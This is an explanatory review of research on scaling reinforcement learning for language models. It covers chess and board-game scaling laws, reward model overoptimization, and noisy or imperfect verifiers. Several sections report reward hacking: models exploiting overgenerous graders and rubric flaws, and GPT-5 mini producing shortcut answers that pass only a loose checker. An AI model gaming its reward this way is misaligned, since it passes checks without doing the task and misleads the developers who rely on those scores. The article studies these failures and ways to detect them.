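BoxNet, where the model plans how to move colored boxes to their targets, is much stronger evidence that coverage can grow. Gemma solved 30 of the 100 puzzles after RL, up from 16. Its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% because it became less reliable on the puzzles it could already solve. It failed one puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before RL and solved it in 749 afterward. Its earlier success rate on that puzzle was almost certainly below 0.3%, so RL on math raised it at least 250-fold, even though the training set didn't include this kind of task.

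RL can also destroy a common ability. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Before RL, Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of the correct programs sorted the list first to save time. After RL on math and code, every program it wrote was too slow, even though Qwen's average score on CodeContests had risen from 19.7% to 31.6%.

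These cases rule out the strong form of both positions. RL can increase coverage, and a model can lose earlier abilities even as its pass@1 rises.

### New routes and rare ones

Cheng and colleagues also had a language model sort answers to 240 questions by the main method used. With 16 answers per question, the average number of distinct methods fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

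Sixteen answers are too small a sample to treat that figure as the share of new methods. A route that the original model takes 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing among them. A second batch of 16 answers from the original model would also contain some routes missing from the first.

For the same reason, wider coverage need not mean new strategies. The Berkeley researchers prove this with the same simplified model of strategy selection that they used to explain RL curves, which has a fixed list of strategies. RL on the training problems favors some of them, and on a new problem the model keeps its old preferences among the favored strategies and drops the rest. If *P* is a probability before RL, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

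*P*(favored and working) / *P*(favored)

Suppose the favored strategies have a combined probability of 20% before RL, and one of them, with a probability of 0.1%, solves the new problem. RL raises the combined probability to 100% and the working strategy's probability to 0.5%. Pass@1 barely changes, but pass@1024 rises from 64% to 99%. If the only working strategy is not a favored one, RL reduces its probability to zero. Coverage can therefore grow or shrink even when RL adds no new strategies.

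The proof shows that a change in preferences among strategies is enough to explain wider coverage. It can't show that RL never creates a strategy, because it assumes a fixed list of them. Whether RL creates strategies or only changes preferences among them also matters less in practice than in the debate. If a model needed thousands of attempts to find a solution before RL and needs only one or two afterward, the developer has gained something useful, whether or not RL created the method. For scaling, it matters more how common RL can make rare successes, and how much that depends on pretraining.

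### A joint law from chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in chess. Small models can learn to play chess fairly well, so they could repeat the whole training process many times, which would take far too much compute with large language models.

They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with written-out reasoning, which consisted of possible continuations of the game in chess notation, followed by the solution. Finally, they ran RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. For this stage, they used four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of size and pretraining.

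They summarized the results in one formula:

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × log<sub>10</sub>(*C* / *C*<sub>ref</sub>)

*R* is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, *L* is the pretraining loss and *C* is the compute used for RL. *C*<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference amount, 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The function *f* gives the score at *C*<sub>ref</sub>, and *g* gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in *C*. The value of *g* depends on the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of pretraining tokens, *T*.

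Pretraining appears in the formula twice. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at 10<sup>16</sup> operations and 0.99 at 10<sup>20</sup>, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by loss exactly matched ranking them by score. Loss predicted scores better after a lot of RL than before any. Longer pretraining also made the RL curve steeper, and the number of tokens affected the slope more than model size did.

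Suppose two checkpoints score 30% and 36% after the same amount of RL, and gain 5 and 7 points from each tenfold increase in RL. After a hundred times as much RL, they would score 40% and 50%, and the gap would have widened from 6 points to 10. More RL would then increase the advantage of good pretraining rather than make up for weak pretraining.

The formula is log-linear in RL compute because most runs ended before their curves leveled off. It has no ceiling, and Shen and colleagues present it as a local trend. The fitted slopes were too low on easy puzzles, where strong models were close to a perfect score.

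### How to divide compute between the stages

For each model size and compute budget, Shen and colleagues compared starting RL early, from a weaker checkpoint, with starting it late, when less compute was left. At small budgets, the best split gave nearly all of the compute to pretraining. RL's best share grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

That increase is partly due to the model's fixed size. A small model gains less and less from more pretraining text, so a larger share of a growing budget goes to RL. When the researchers also used their formula to choose the model size, the best RL share rose more slowly, from about 20% at the budget best suited to a 50-million-parameter model to 28% at the budget best suited to a 680-million-parameter model. The best amount of pretraining text stayed close to the amount given by the Chinchilla formula.

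These percentages aren't reliable enough for frontier developers to copy, because the simulated budgets end at 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and a formula without a ceiling will overstate the value of RL once real curves begin to flatten. The study also measures compute in arithmetic operations, while developers pay for GPU time, which RL often uses less efficiently than pretraining. The direction of the trend is more credible than the numbers, because it follows from diminishing returns to pretraining, which the experiments measured directly.

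The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the metric. RL improved pass@16 in the smallest model, but in the larger ones pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 further than spending the same compute on RL. A developer who wants one good answer should therefore move to RL sooner than one who can generate many answers and check them.

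### What RL did to the moves

Shen and colleagues used chess to test the idea that RL only sharpens a model's existing preferences. Ordinary text has too many possible continuations to list, but a chess position has few enough legal moves that they could estimate the probability a model gave to each one. Uniform sharpening would raise every move's probability to the same power and then rescale the results to sum to one. A power of 2, for example, would turn odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. RL did sharpen the models' preferences on average, but a single power fitted the changes only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied a great deal between positions.

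On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@1 rose without much change in pass@16.

The 5% threshold is generous, since a move with a probability of 4% would appear about half the time in 16 attempts. Making such a move more likely is valuable, but it is weak evidence that RL discovered something. The written-out reasoning is similarly weak evidence of discovery. After RL, the models considered more alternatives at each step and proposed better moves, but they looked no further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

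Chess puzzles have a single correct solution and a tiny vocabulary, so Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with language. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onward. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning and RL on about 25,000 math problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

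This is encouraging, but the checkpoints come from one pretraining run of one model. Loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't test how the best split between pretraining and RL changes with the size of a language model.

### One loss for every stage

If pretraining and RL depend on each other this closely, treating them as separate objectives may be a mistake. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a suitably chosen form of RL is the same as next-token training on the model's own correct answers.

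The derivation is short. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes answer *y* to a problem, and let *p* be the sum of π(*y*) over all correct answers, which is its chance of success. Pretraining raises the logarithm of the probability of a text, so consider raising log *p*. Its gradient is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*:

∇log *p* = Σ<sub>correct *y*</sub> [π(*y*) / *p*] ∇log π(*y*)

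The term in brackets is the probability of *y* given that the answer is correct. The right-hand side is therefore the usual pretraining gradient, averaged over the model's correct answers. A developer can sample answers, discard the wrong ones and train on the rest as if they were ordinary text.

The simplest standard form of RL raises *p* instead of log *p*. Its gradient is the gradient of log *p* multiplied by *p*, so a problem that the model solves 90% of the time counts 90 times as much as one it solves 1% of the time. Using log *p* removes that imbalance in principle. In practice, the developer samples *N* answers and gives each correct one a weight of *N* divided by the number of correct answers. A problem with no correct answers still contributes nothing, so on average each problem counts in proportion to 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is the formula for pass@*N*. With one sample,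 this method matches the standard form, and with more samples, hard problems count for more.

In one comparison by Song and colleagues, the standard form was more accurate on math, while the logarithmic form solved more problems at least once in several attempts. Some of the narrowing of coverage that other researchers attribute to RL may therefore come from the standard form, which favors problems the model can already solve.

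Under the shared loss, web text, worked examples and the model's own successful attempts are different kinds of data in one mixture. A developer can change the proportions gradually, and the usual sequence of training stages is the special case in which they change abruptly. In this framework, the pretraining and RL objectives, which Amodei named as separate examples of objectives that scale, are the same formula applied to two sources of data.

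The data sources still behave very differently under the same loss, because RL needs the model to succeed occasionally, while training on fixed text doesn't. This suggests that the loss alone can't explain why one kind of training keeps improving a model and another stops, and that the supply and difficulty of the data deserve much of the attention usually given to the objective.

Song and colleagues tested gradual mixing on a 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch with 20 billion tokens of general text, 510 million tokens of worked puzzle solutions, and RL on puzzles. The best mixed runs ended with higher accuracy than the best staged runs, including on puzzles larger than any in training, but staged training gave higher accuracy at intermediate compute budgets. The researchers tried six staged configurations and a larger grid of mixed ones, so part of the mixed runs' lead may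 come from having more chances to find a good setting.

Mixing helped more clearly with forgetting. Models that saw the puzzle solutions during pretraining kept about as much general ability as a model that had never seen them, while the staged models lost some. In a 0.76-billion-parameter model, adding a small amount of varied text to RL on math reduced forgetting and left math accuracy almost unchanged, but lowered coding accuracy. When the researchers later trained these models on coding, the ones with mixed data started behind the staged model but finished ahead. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the study includes no scaling law for choosing the proportions, so it is unknown whether the advantage would grow or disappear in a frontier model.

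## Rewards that only approximate the goal

A program can check the answer to a math problem, but not the quality of a letter of condolence or a novel. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that open-ended writing has no reliable checker, and that models optimized without one tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. Developers therefore use scores that only approximate what they want. These scores can lack fidelity, meaning that a higher score does not always indicate a better model.

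The usual stand-in is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number, *r*, and predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores five points higher has a 99.3% chance. The formula doesn't cap *r*, so RL can keep raising the score long after the answers have stopped improving.

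### Why quality can fall while the score rises

An answer may score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces both. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much real quality:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error vary equally, only half of every gain in the score comes from better answers, but more optimization never makes the answers worse.

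Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but they also observed quality falling, so simple noise could not be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that the reward model learns from comparisons of answers the original model wrote. As RL changes the model, its answers become unlike any in those comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate. When it rates some of these new answers far too highly, training steers the model toward them.

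### Two curves with a peak

Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimized a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked how the large one scored the results.

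They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was RL. In both cases they measured how far the output had moved from the original model's by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The true score, meaning the large model's, followed these curves:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

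RL: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimization and β how quickly that benefit declines. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.2 as illustrative values, the true score is highest when selecting from about 1,400 answers. Selecting from a million would give a worse result than selecting from 100.

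For RL, the slope is α − β − β log *d*, which reaches zero at

*d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>

The gain at the peak is β times the distance *d* at which the peak occurs, and it disappears at *e* (about 2.7) times that distance. Without a penalty on divergence, the KL divergence in these runs grew roughly as the square of the number of updates, so *d*, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. A run that peaked after 1,000 updates would so have lost its whole gain by about update 2,700, while its scores from the small reward model kept rising.

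The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The RL formula can't hold near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite. The two curves shouldn't be compared at equal divergence, because RL moves the model much further for the same improvement.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimization before quality fell. In the RL experiments, α stayed about the same at every size, so the benefit came from a lower β. The formula's peak gain is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak from 5.0 to 10.9.

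More comparisons also raised the true score, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, whereas training on the same ones four times brought no improvement.

Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, with a similar gap between the reported and the true score. This suggests that stronger models don't find the reward model's mistakes sooner, but a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about frontier models.

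In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence, like the one in NVIDIA's long RL runs, had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the true score from declining but didn't raise its peak. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Using a large reward model in place of human judges made the study possible, but it also made the problem simpler than it is in practice. The model's scores were always consistent, unlike people's judgments, and it had the same basic design as the models trained to imitate it.

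### How much a set of comparisons can teach

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers and *p* is the share of them that suit a given prompt. Apart from constants, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*.

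Both limits follow from the fact that the best of *m* independent draws from a bell curve beats the average by about σ√(2 log *m*). A set of *M* comparisons includes at most 2*M* answers, so even someone who learned the exact quality of each could do no better than pick the best of them. Under the divergence limit, picking the best of *n* answers uses a divergence of about log *n*, so a budget of *K* allows a choice among roughly *e*<sup>*K*</sup> answers.

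When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, which means raising the number of comparisons, *M*, to the fourth power. Ignoring constants, a developer who has 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Increasing them to 10,000 would raise the gain by only 15%. Allowing more divergence doesn't help. In this model, extra compute can't make up for missing preference data either, because the data limit doesn't depend on the number of training operations.

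The theorem assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve, that developers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good or which prompts will come up, and that the original model isn't already more likely to produce better answers. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because it means comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A real reward model can learn that arithmetic mistakes are bad and apply this to new answers, so the theorem's conclusion may be too pessimistic for real data.

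Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They recorded the highest true gain from best-of-*n* sampling. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The same pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

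A curve in plain log *M* explained 99.0% of the variation, however, which is statistically indistinguishable from the fit of √log *M*. With noiseless labels, √log *M* fit the two larger reward models better. The choice matters a lot for long forecasts. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a million comparisons under plain log *M* and a trillion under √log *M*. These estimates are rough at best, because the fitted curves also include a constant term. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √log *M* grows by only 40% over the whole range tested. The safer conclusion is that returns to preference data are logarithmic or slower, and eventually worse than any of the power laws for pretraining. The researchers have not yet tested human labels or RL.

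### Grading against a rubric

Many developers now replace the single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model grades each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For a medical prompt, one criterion might be that the answer mentions a certain side effect. Criteria like this are easier to grade than overall quality, but both the grader and the rubric can be wrong.

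In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

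| Grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong new credits, early in training | Wrong new credits, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 83% | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92% | 15–21% | 15–21% |
| Strong, science | 92% | 19–28% | 19–28% |

The ranges for the strong grader cover the whole run because its error rate showed no upward trend. The weak grader's error rate grew during training, so its early accuracy overstated its later accuracy. Under the weak grader, scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by update 450. Under the strong grader, they were still rising at the end. The researchers trained each combination only once, and the panel consists of models, but 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed the same growth in errors under the weak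 medical grader.

Using a better grader did not fix the problems with the rubric. After training with the strong medical grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't use it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content. The researchers can't show that this imbalance caused the declines in correctness and conciseness, but a reward that mostly counts what an answer includes does little to encourage brevity.

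### How much error a checker can have

Even the automatic checks used for math and code make mistakes. Many of these matter less than one might expect. Suppose a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones. On average a correct answer earns 1 − *b* and a wrong one earns *a*, so the difference is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

RL compares each answer with others to the same problem, so the learning signal depends on *J*, the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, *J* is 0.7 and the signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect checker. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that as long as *J* is positive, random errors mainly change how fast the model learns. If *J* is zero, the model has nothing to learn from, and if it is negative, training makes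 wrong answers more likely.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested the effect of incorrect rewards by training an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. They chose groups of answers at random and inverted all the test results in each group. Inverting 20% of the groups leaves 60% of the average signal, because the wrong updates cancel an equal number of right ones. The final score stayed within 1 point of the noise-free score at error rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40%. However, the uncertainty is larger than the differences measured at error rates up to 30%. At 20%, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

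Inverting test results for individual answers did more damage than inverting them for whole groups, even at an error rate of 10%. When a language model replaced the tests, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier work overstated how well training tolerates noise, partly because a dataset of supposedly wrong labels included correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, resolves most of this dispute by separating kinds of error. Random mistakes don't push training in a consistent direction. When the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

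A checker's most harmful errors are those a model can learn to cause. In one arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a repeatable false acceptance reduced pass@1 from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model never exploited another error that occurred only half the time. A checker's overall error rate is therefore not very informative unless we also know whether its errors are repeatable.

How well a model learns from imperfect rewards also depends on its earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generalized from unreliable or limited rewards only if it had first trained on written-out reasoning. Training on the final solutions to the same problems wasn't enough.

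### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

If a checker accepts a share *p* of all answers, and a share *q* of the accepted answers are wrong, the model is correct a share *p*(1 − *q*) of the time. The reward depends only on *p*, so it can rise while correctness falls if *q* grows fast enough to outweigh the rise in *p*.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) produced an extreme case using a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a checker that examined only part of each answer. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker would accept and 40% wrong answers that it would reject. After RL, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers designed the task to make this likely, so the result shows how large the gap can be but gives little evidence of how often it occurs.

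In a simpler simulation, the effect of RL depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, RL improved correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. When more of the accepted answers are wrong, RL rewards more errors, which can make them even more common.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably detect this from the training record. The checker gives the same rewards whether every answer it accepts is correct or some are wrong, so the updates and everything computed from them are also the same. More logging doesn't help, because the missing information is whether the accepted answers are correct.

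Mahmoud and colleagues nevertheless found a useful warning sign in their model's own probabilities. They took answers the model wrote when it could see the rubric and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing it. This measure closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked at about the same time. The proof rules out a guarantee for every possible pattern of errors, but a warning sign only has to work for the patterns that occur, so the two results are compatible.

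In most studies, the true reward is an estimate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where they could compute it exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action, and a program determined which facts had decided the outcome. They trained the model with various flawed rewards. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

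| Reward used in training | True score afterward (0.731 before) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Based on slightly outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| 5% random noise | 0.821 |
| 15% random noise | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% random noise | 0.641 |
| Overgenerous | 0.667, 0.639 |

The outdated rules gave many answers the wrong score but mostly ranked them in the right order, which is what matters for RL. In the first overgenerous run, the reward was 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Noise did more harm than in the Python experiments, probably because it affected each of ten facts separately, so a 15% noise rate changed the reward for about 80% of answers.

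For the same amount of misranking, overgenerous checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as overly strict ones. Overgenerous checkers were also more damaging when the researchers repeated the work with other software and models, but they did much less damage than before, and the researchers could not explain why.

A stricter check can sometimes remove the problem. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two identical models to infer a general rule from examples. For one model, the checker tested each rule only on the original examples. For the other, a stricter checker tested it on a copy of the task with the objects renamed. The gap between the reward and the stricter measure kept widening with the looser checker but stayed near zero with the stricter one.

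The researchers also counted shortcuts by finished models, meaning answers that passed only the looser test. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Testing a model only at low effort can therefore miss weaknesses that appear when it uses more computation to answer.

### Fresh labels and better graders

Overoptimization in its original form depends on a reward model that stays fixed while the language model changes. Developers can collect new labels during training so that the reward model learns about the answers the language model now writes. When Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust each update, the model ended up 95.2% correct instead of 2.2%. Checking every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%.

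Fresh labels might also loosen the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, which applies to selection from one fixed set of possible answers. If training improves the model's typical answer, a new round of comparisons can start from that higher level. In the best case, ten rounds of 1,000 comparisons would bring ten times the gain of one such round, whereas a single round of 10,000 would bring only 15% more. In practice, each round would surely bring less than the one before. The researchers leave this kind of data collection to future work.

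Training may also need the labels often. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that alternated a flawed checker with a perfect one. With the perfect checker every ten updates, progress was delayed but no longer plateaued, while preventing collapse required using it every second update. In another study, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. If people have to supply the labels, longer training may require more of them, which compute alone can't provide.

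Better graders need fewer corrections. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which training with graders that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Higher accuracy doesn't always help much, though, as one math checker that was far more accurate than the standard one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Developers also have to check that a grader stays accurate on the answers the model learns to write. Even a perfect grader can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric.

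### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Developers could avoid much of this trouble if training on math and code also improved writing, planning and judgment. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He expects a growing variety of RL tasks to make models generalize, as broad web text did for GPT-2. He still has some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He is almost certain that AI will be able to do them, but he can imagine models that master everything checkable and transfer only part of that skill to other work.

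*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested carry-over directly by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, with the same RL method but different prompts and rewards. It measured math ability on MATH500 and the quality of open-ended answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. For comparison, it included General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on 46 times as many checkable questions.

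| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math, automatic check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, model checks final answer | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training only on math problems with checkable answers greatly improved open-ended answers, giving 71% of the gain from chat training on Arena-Hard and 45% on AlpacaEval. Moving to a much larger set of checkable questions added almost nothing, while the chat-trained model kept improving on open-ended tasks as it trained on more chat prompts. Training on chat with a reward model also improved math almost as much as training on math did.

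These results support Amodei's claim that carry-over exists, but it looks partial, which is how he said his forecast could fail. The results don't settle the matter, because the starting model had only been through pretraining. Some of its early gain may come from learning to respond like an assistant, which any kind of RL might teach. The researchers also checked for improved reasoning in math but not in chat. Anthropic trains much larger models on a far wider range of tasks, and Amodei expects that breadth to make the difference.

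The comparison may also favor the reward model, because it was trained on human preferences and the benchmarks measure a similar kind of preference. Length and formatting don't account for the chat-trained model's lead, which was still 77.0% to 62.8% after Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for both. But a judge that compares two chat replies can't determine whether a novel is worth reading or a Mars mission would succeed, so the test provides the least evidence about the tasks that worry Amodei most.

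## Self-play and generated tasks

The rules of a board game determine who won, so the reward is exact. But a program that always plays the same opponent soon wins nearly every game, and it learns almost nothing from rewards that hardly vary. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner and improves with it. The learner keeps winning about half its games, so the reward stays informative while each win takes more skill.

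Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players, show how fast a fixed opponent loses its value. Player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

Elo ratings use the formula behind reward models, on a different scale. A player 400 points ahead scores 91%, and one 800 points ahead scores 99%, so a learner that pulls 800 points ahead of a fixed opponent wins almost every game.

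Self-play also generates as many games as a developer can pay to run, but improvement stops at perfect play, which a tic-tac-toe program reaches almost immediately.

### Ratings that rise with compute

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns chess, Go and similar games entirely from self-play. Before each move, it uses a neural network to search possible continuations. The network plays better with search than without it, so it can learn from the games it plays that way. As the network improves, so does the search.

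In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 such models on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex is convenient because the board can be any size and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. After a flat start, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, then leveled off at perfect play. Each increase of one in the board's width raised that limit by about 500 points relative to random play and multiplied the compute needed to reach it by seven. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore takes roughly 118,000 times as much compute as on a 3×3 board.

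Jones also used results from small boards to predict the curves for larger ones, and the predictions improved with more board sizes. This is a stronger test than extending one curve, because it requires forecasting a harder problem from easier ones.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, but ratings rose only about 220 points per tenfold increase. They can't explain why the gains differ from those in Hex, though they varied only the width of their networks, while Jones also varied the depth. The Connect Four curve is about the cleanest scaling curve in RL. Ratings followed the trend until the agents were within 10 points of a perfect player, then leveled off because the agents had almost no room left to improve.

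As Jones points out, ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner could keep beating its latest copy while cycling through the same three moves. Both studies guarded against this by comparing their agents with perfect or nearly perfect players, which don't exist for most tasks.

### The same measure without an opponent

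Most tasks that developers care about have no opponent. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind study, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) applied Elo ratings to two single-player video games, the shooter Starpilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. They had every pair of trained agents play the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They used these contests only to measure the agents, which did not train against one another.

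Ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, as in the board games.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Contests won with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 220 | 59% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 60% |

The last four rows are strikingly close, but this may be a coincidence, since the studies define both contests and compute differently.

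Zheng and colleagues fitted their law to runs of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations. At 10<sup>18</sup>, its predictions were off by about 6 percentage points when converted to win rates. A similar law for the average game score extrapolated much worse, and for Craftax it didn't fit the runs used to build it. A game's designers choose the size of its rewards, so an agent's score can stay flat while the agent improves a lot, then jump when it reaches a large reward. A rating reflects any improvement that lets one agent outscore another on the same level.

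The researchers then used their laws to choose the settings for a run of 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The resulting agent scored 54.0% on Craftax, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result. The run used 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier result used 4 billion, so it shows what an agent can achieve with a lot of compute rather than how efficiently it can learn from experience.

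That run also gives some reason for caution about the law. From 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the law predicted a gain of 224 points on Craftax, but the rating rose by only 98 from the best result at the smaller budget. On Starpilot, the rating rose by 202 points instead of the predicted 241. Some of the shortfall may come from testing only one model size at the largest budget. Still, both ratings fell below the law's predictions at the point furthest from the data, where a bend would first show up.

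### When one reward hides another

At small compute budgets in Craftax, the larger of two model sizes did better at 10<sup>14</sup> operations, worse at 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and better again at 10<sup>15</sup>.

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that this results from the order in which the agents learn to collect rewards. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which is fairly easy. Later they learn to find the entrance to a dungeon, which gives more reward. On the first level that door is already open, so they can enter without fighting, and during the transition they stop fighting. Because they are replacing one skill with another rather than adding a new one, a larger network has no advantage, and a smaller one gets more practice for the same compute. Records of which achievements the agents unlocked support this account. It resembles a known problem called ray interference, in which progress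 on one reward suppresses learning about another.

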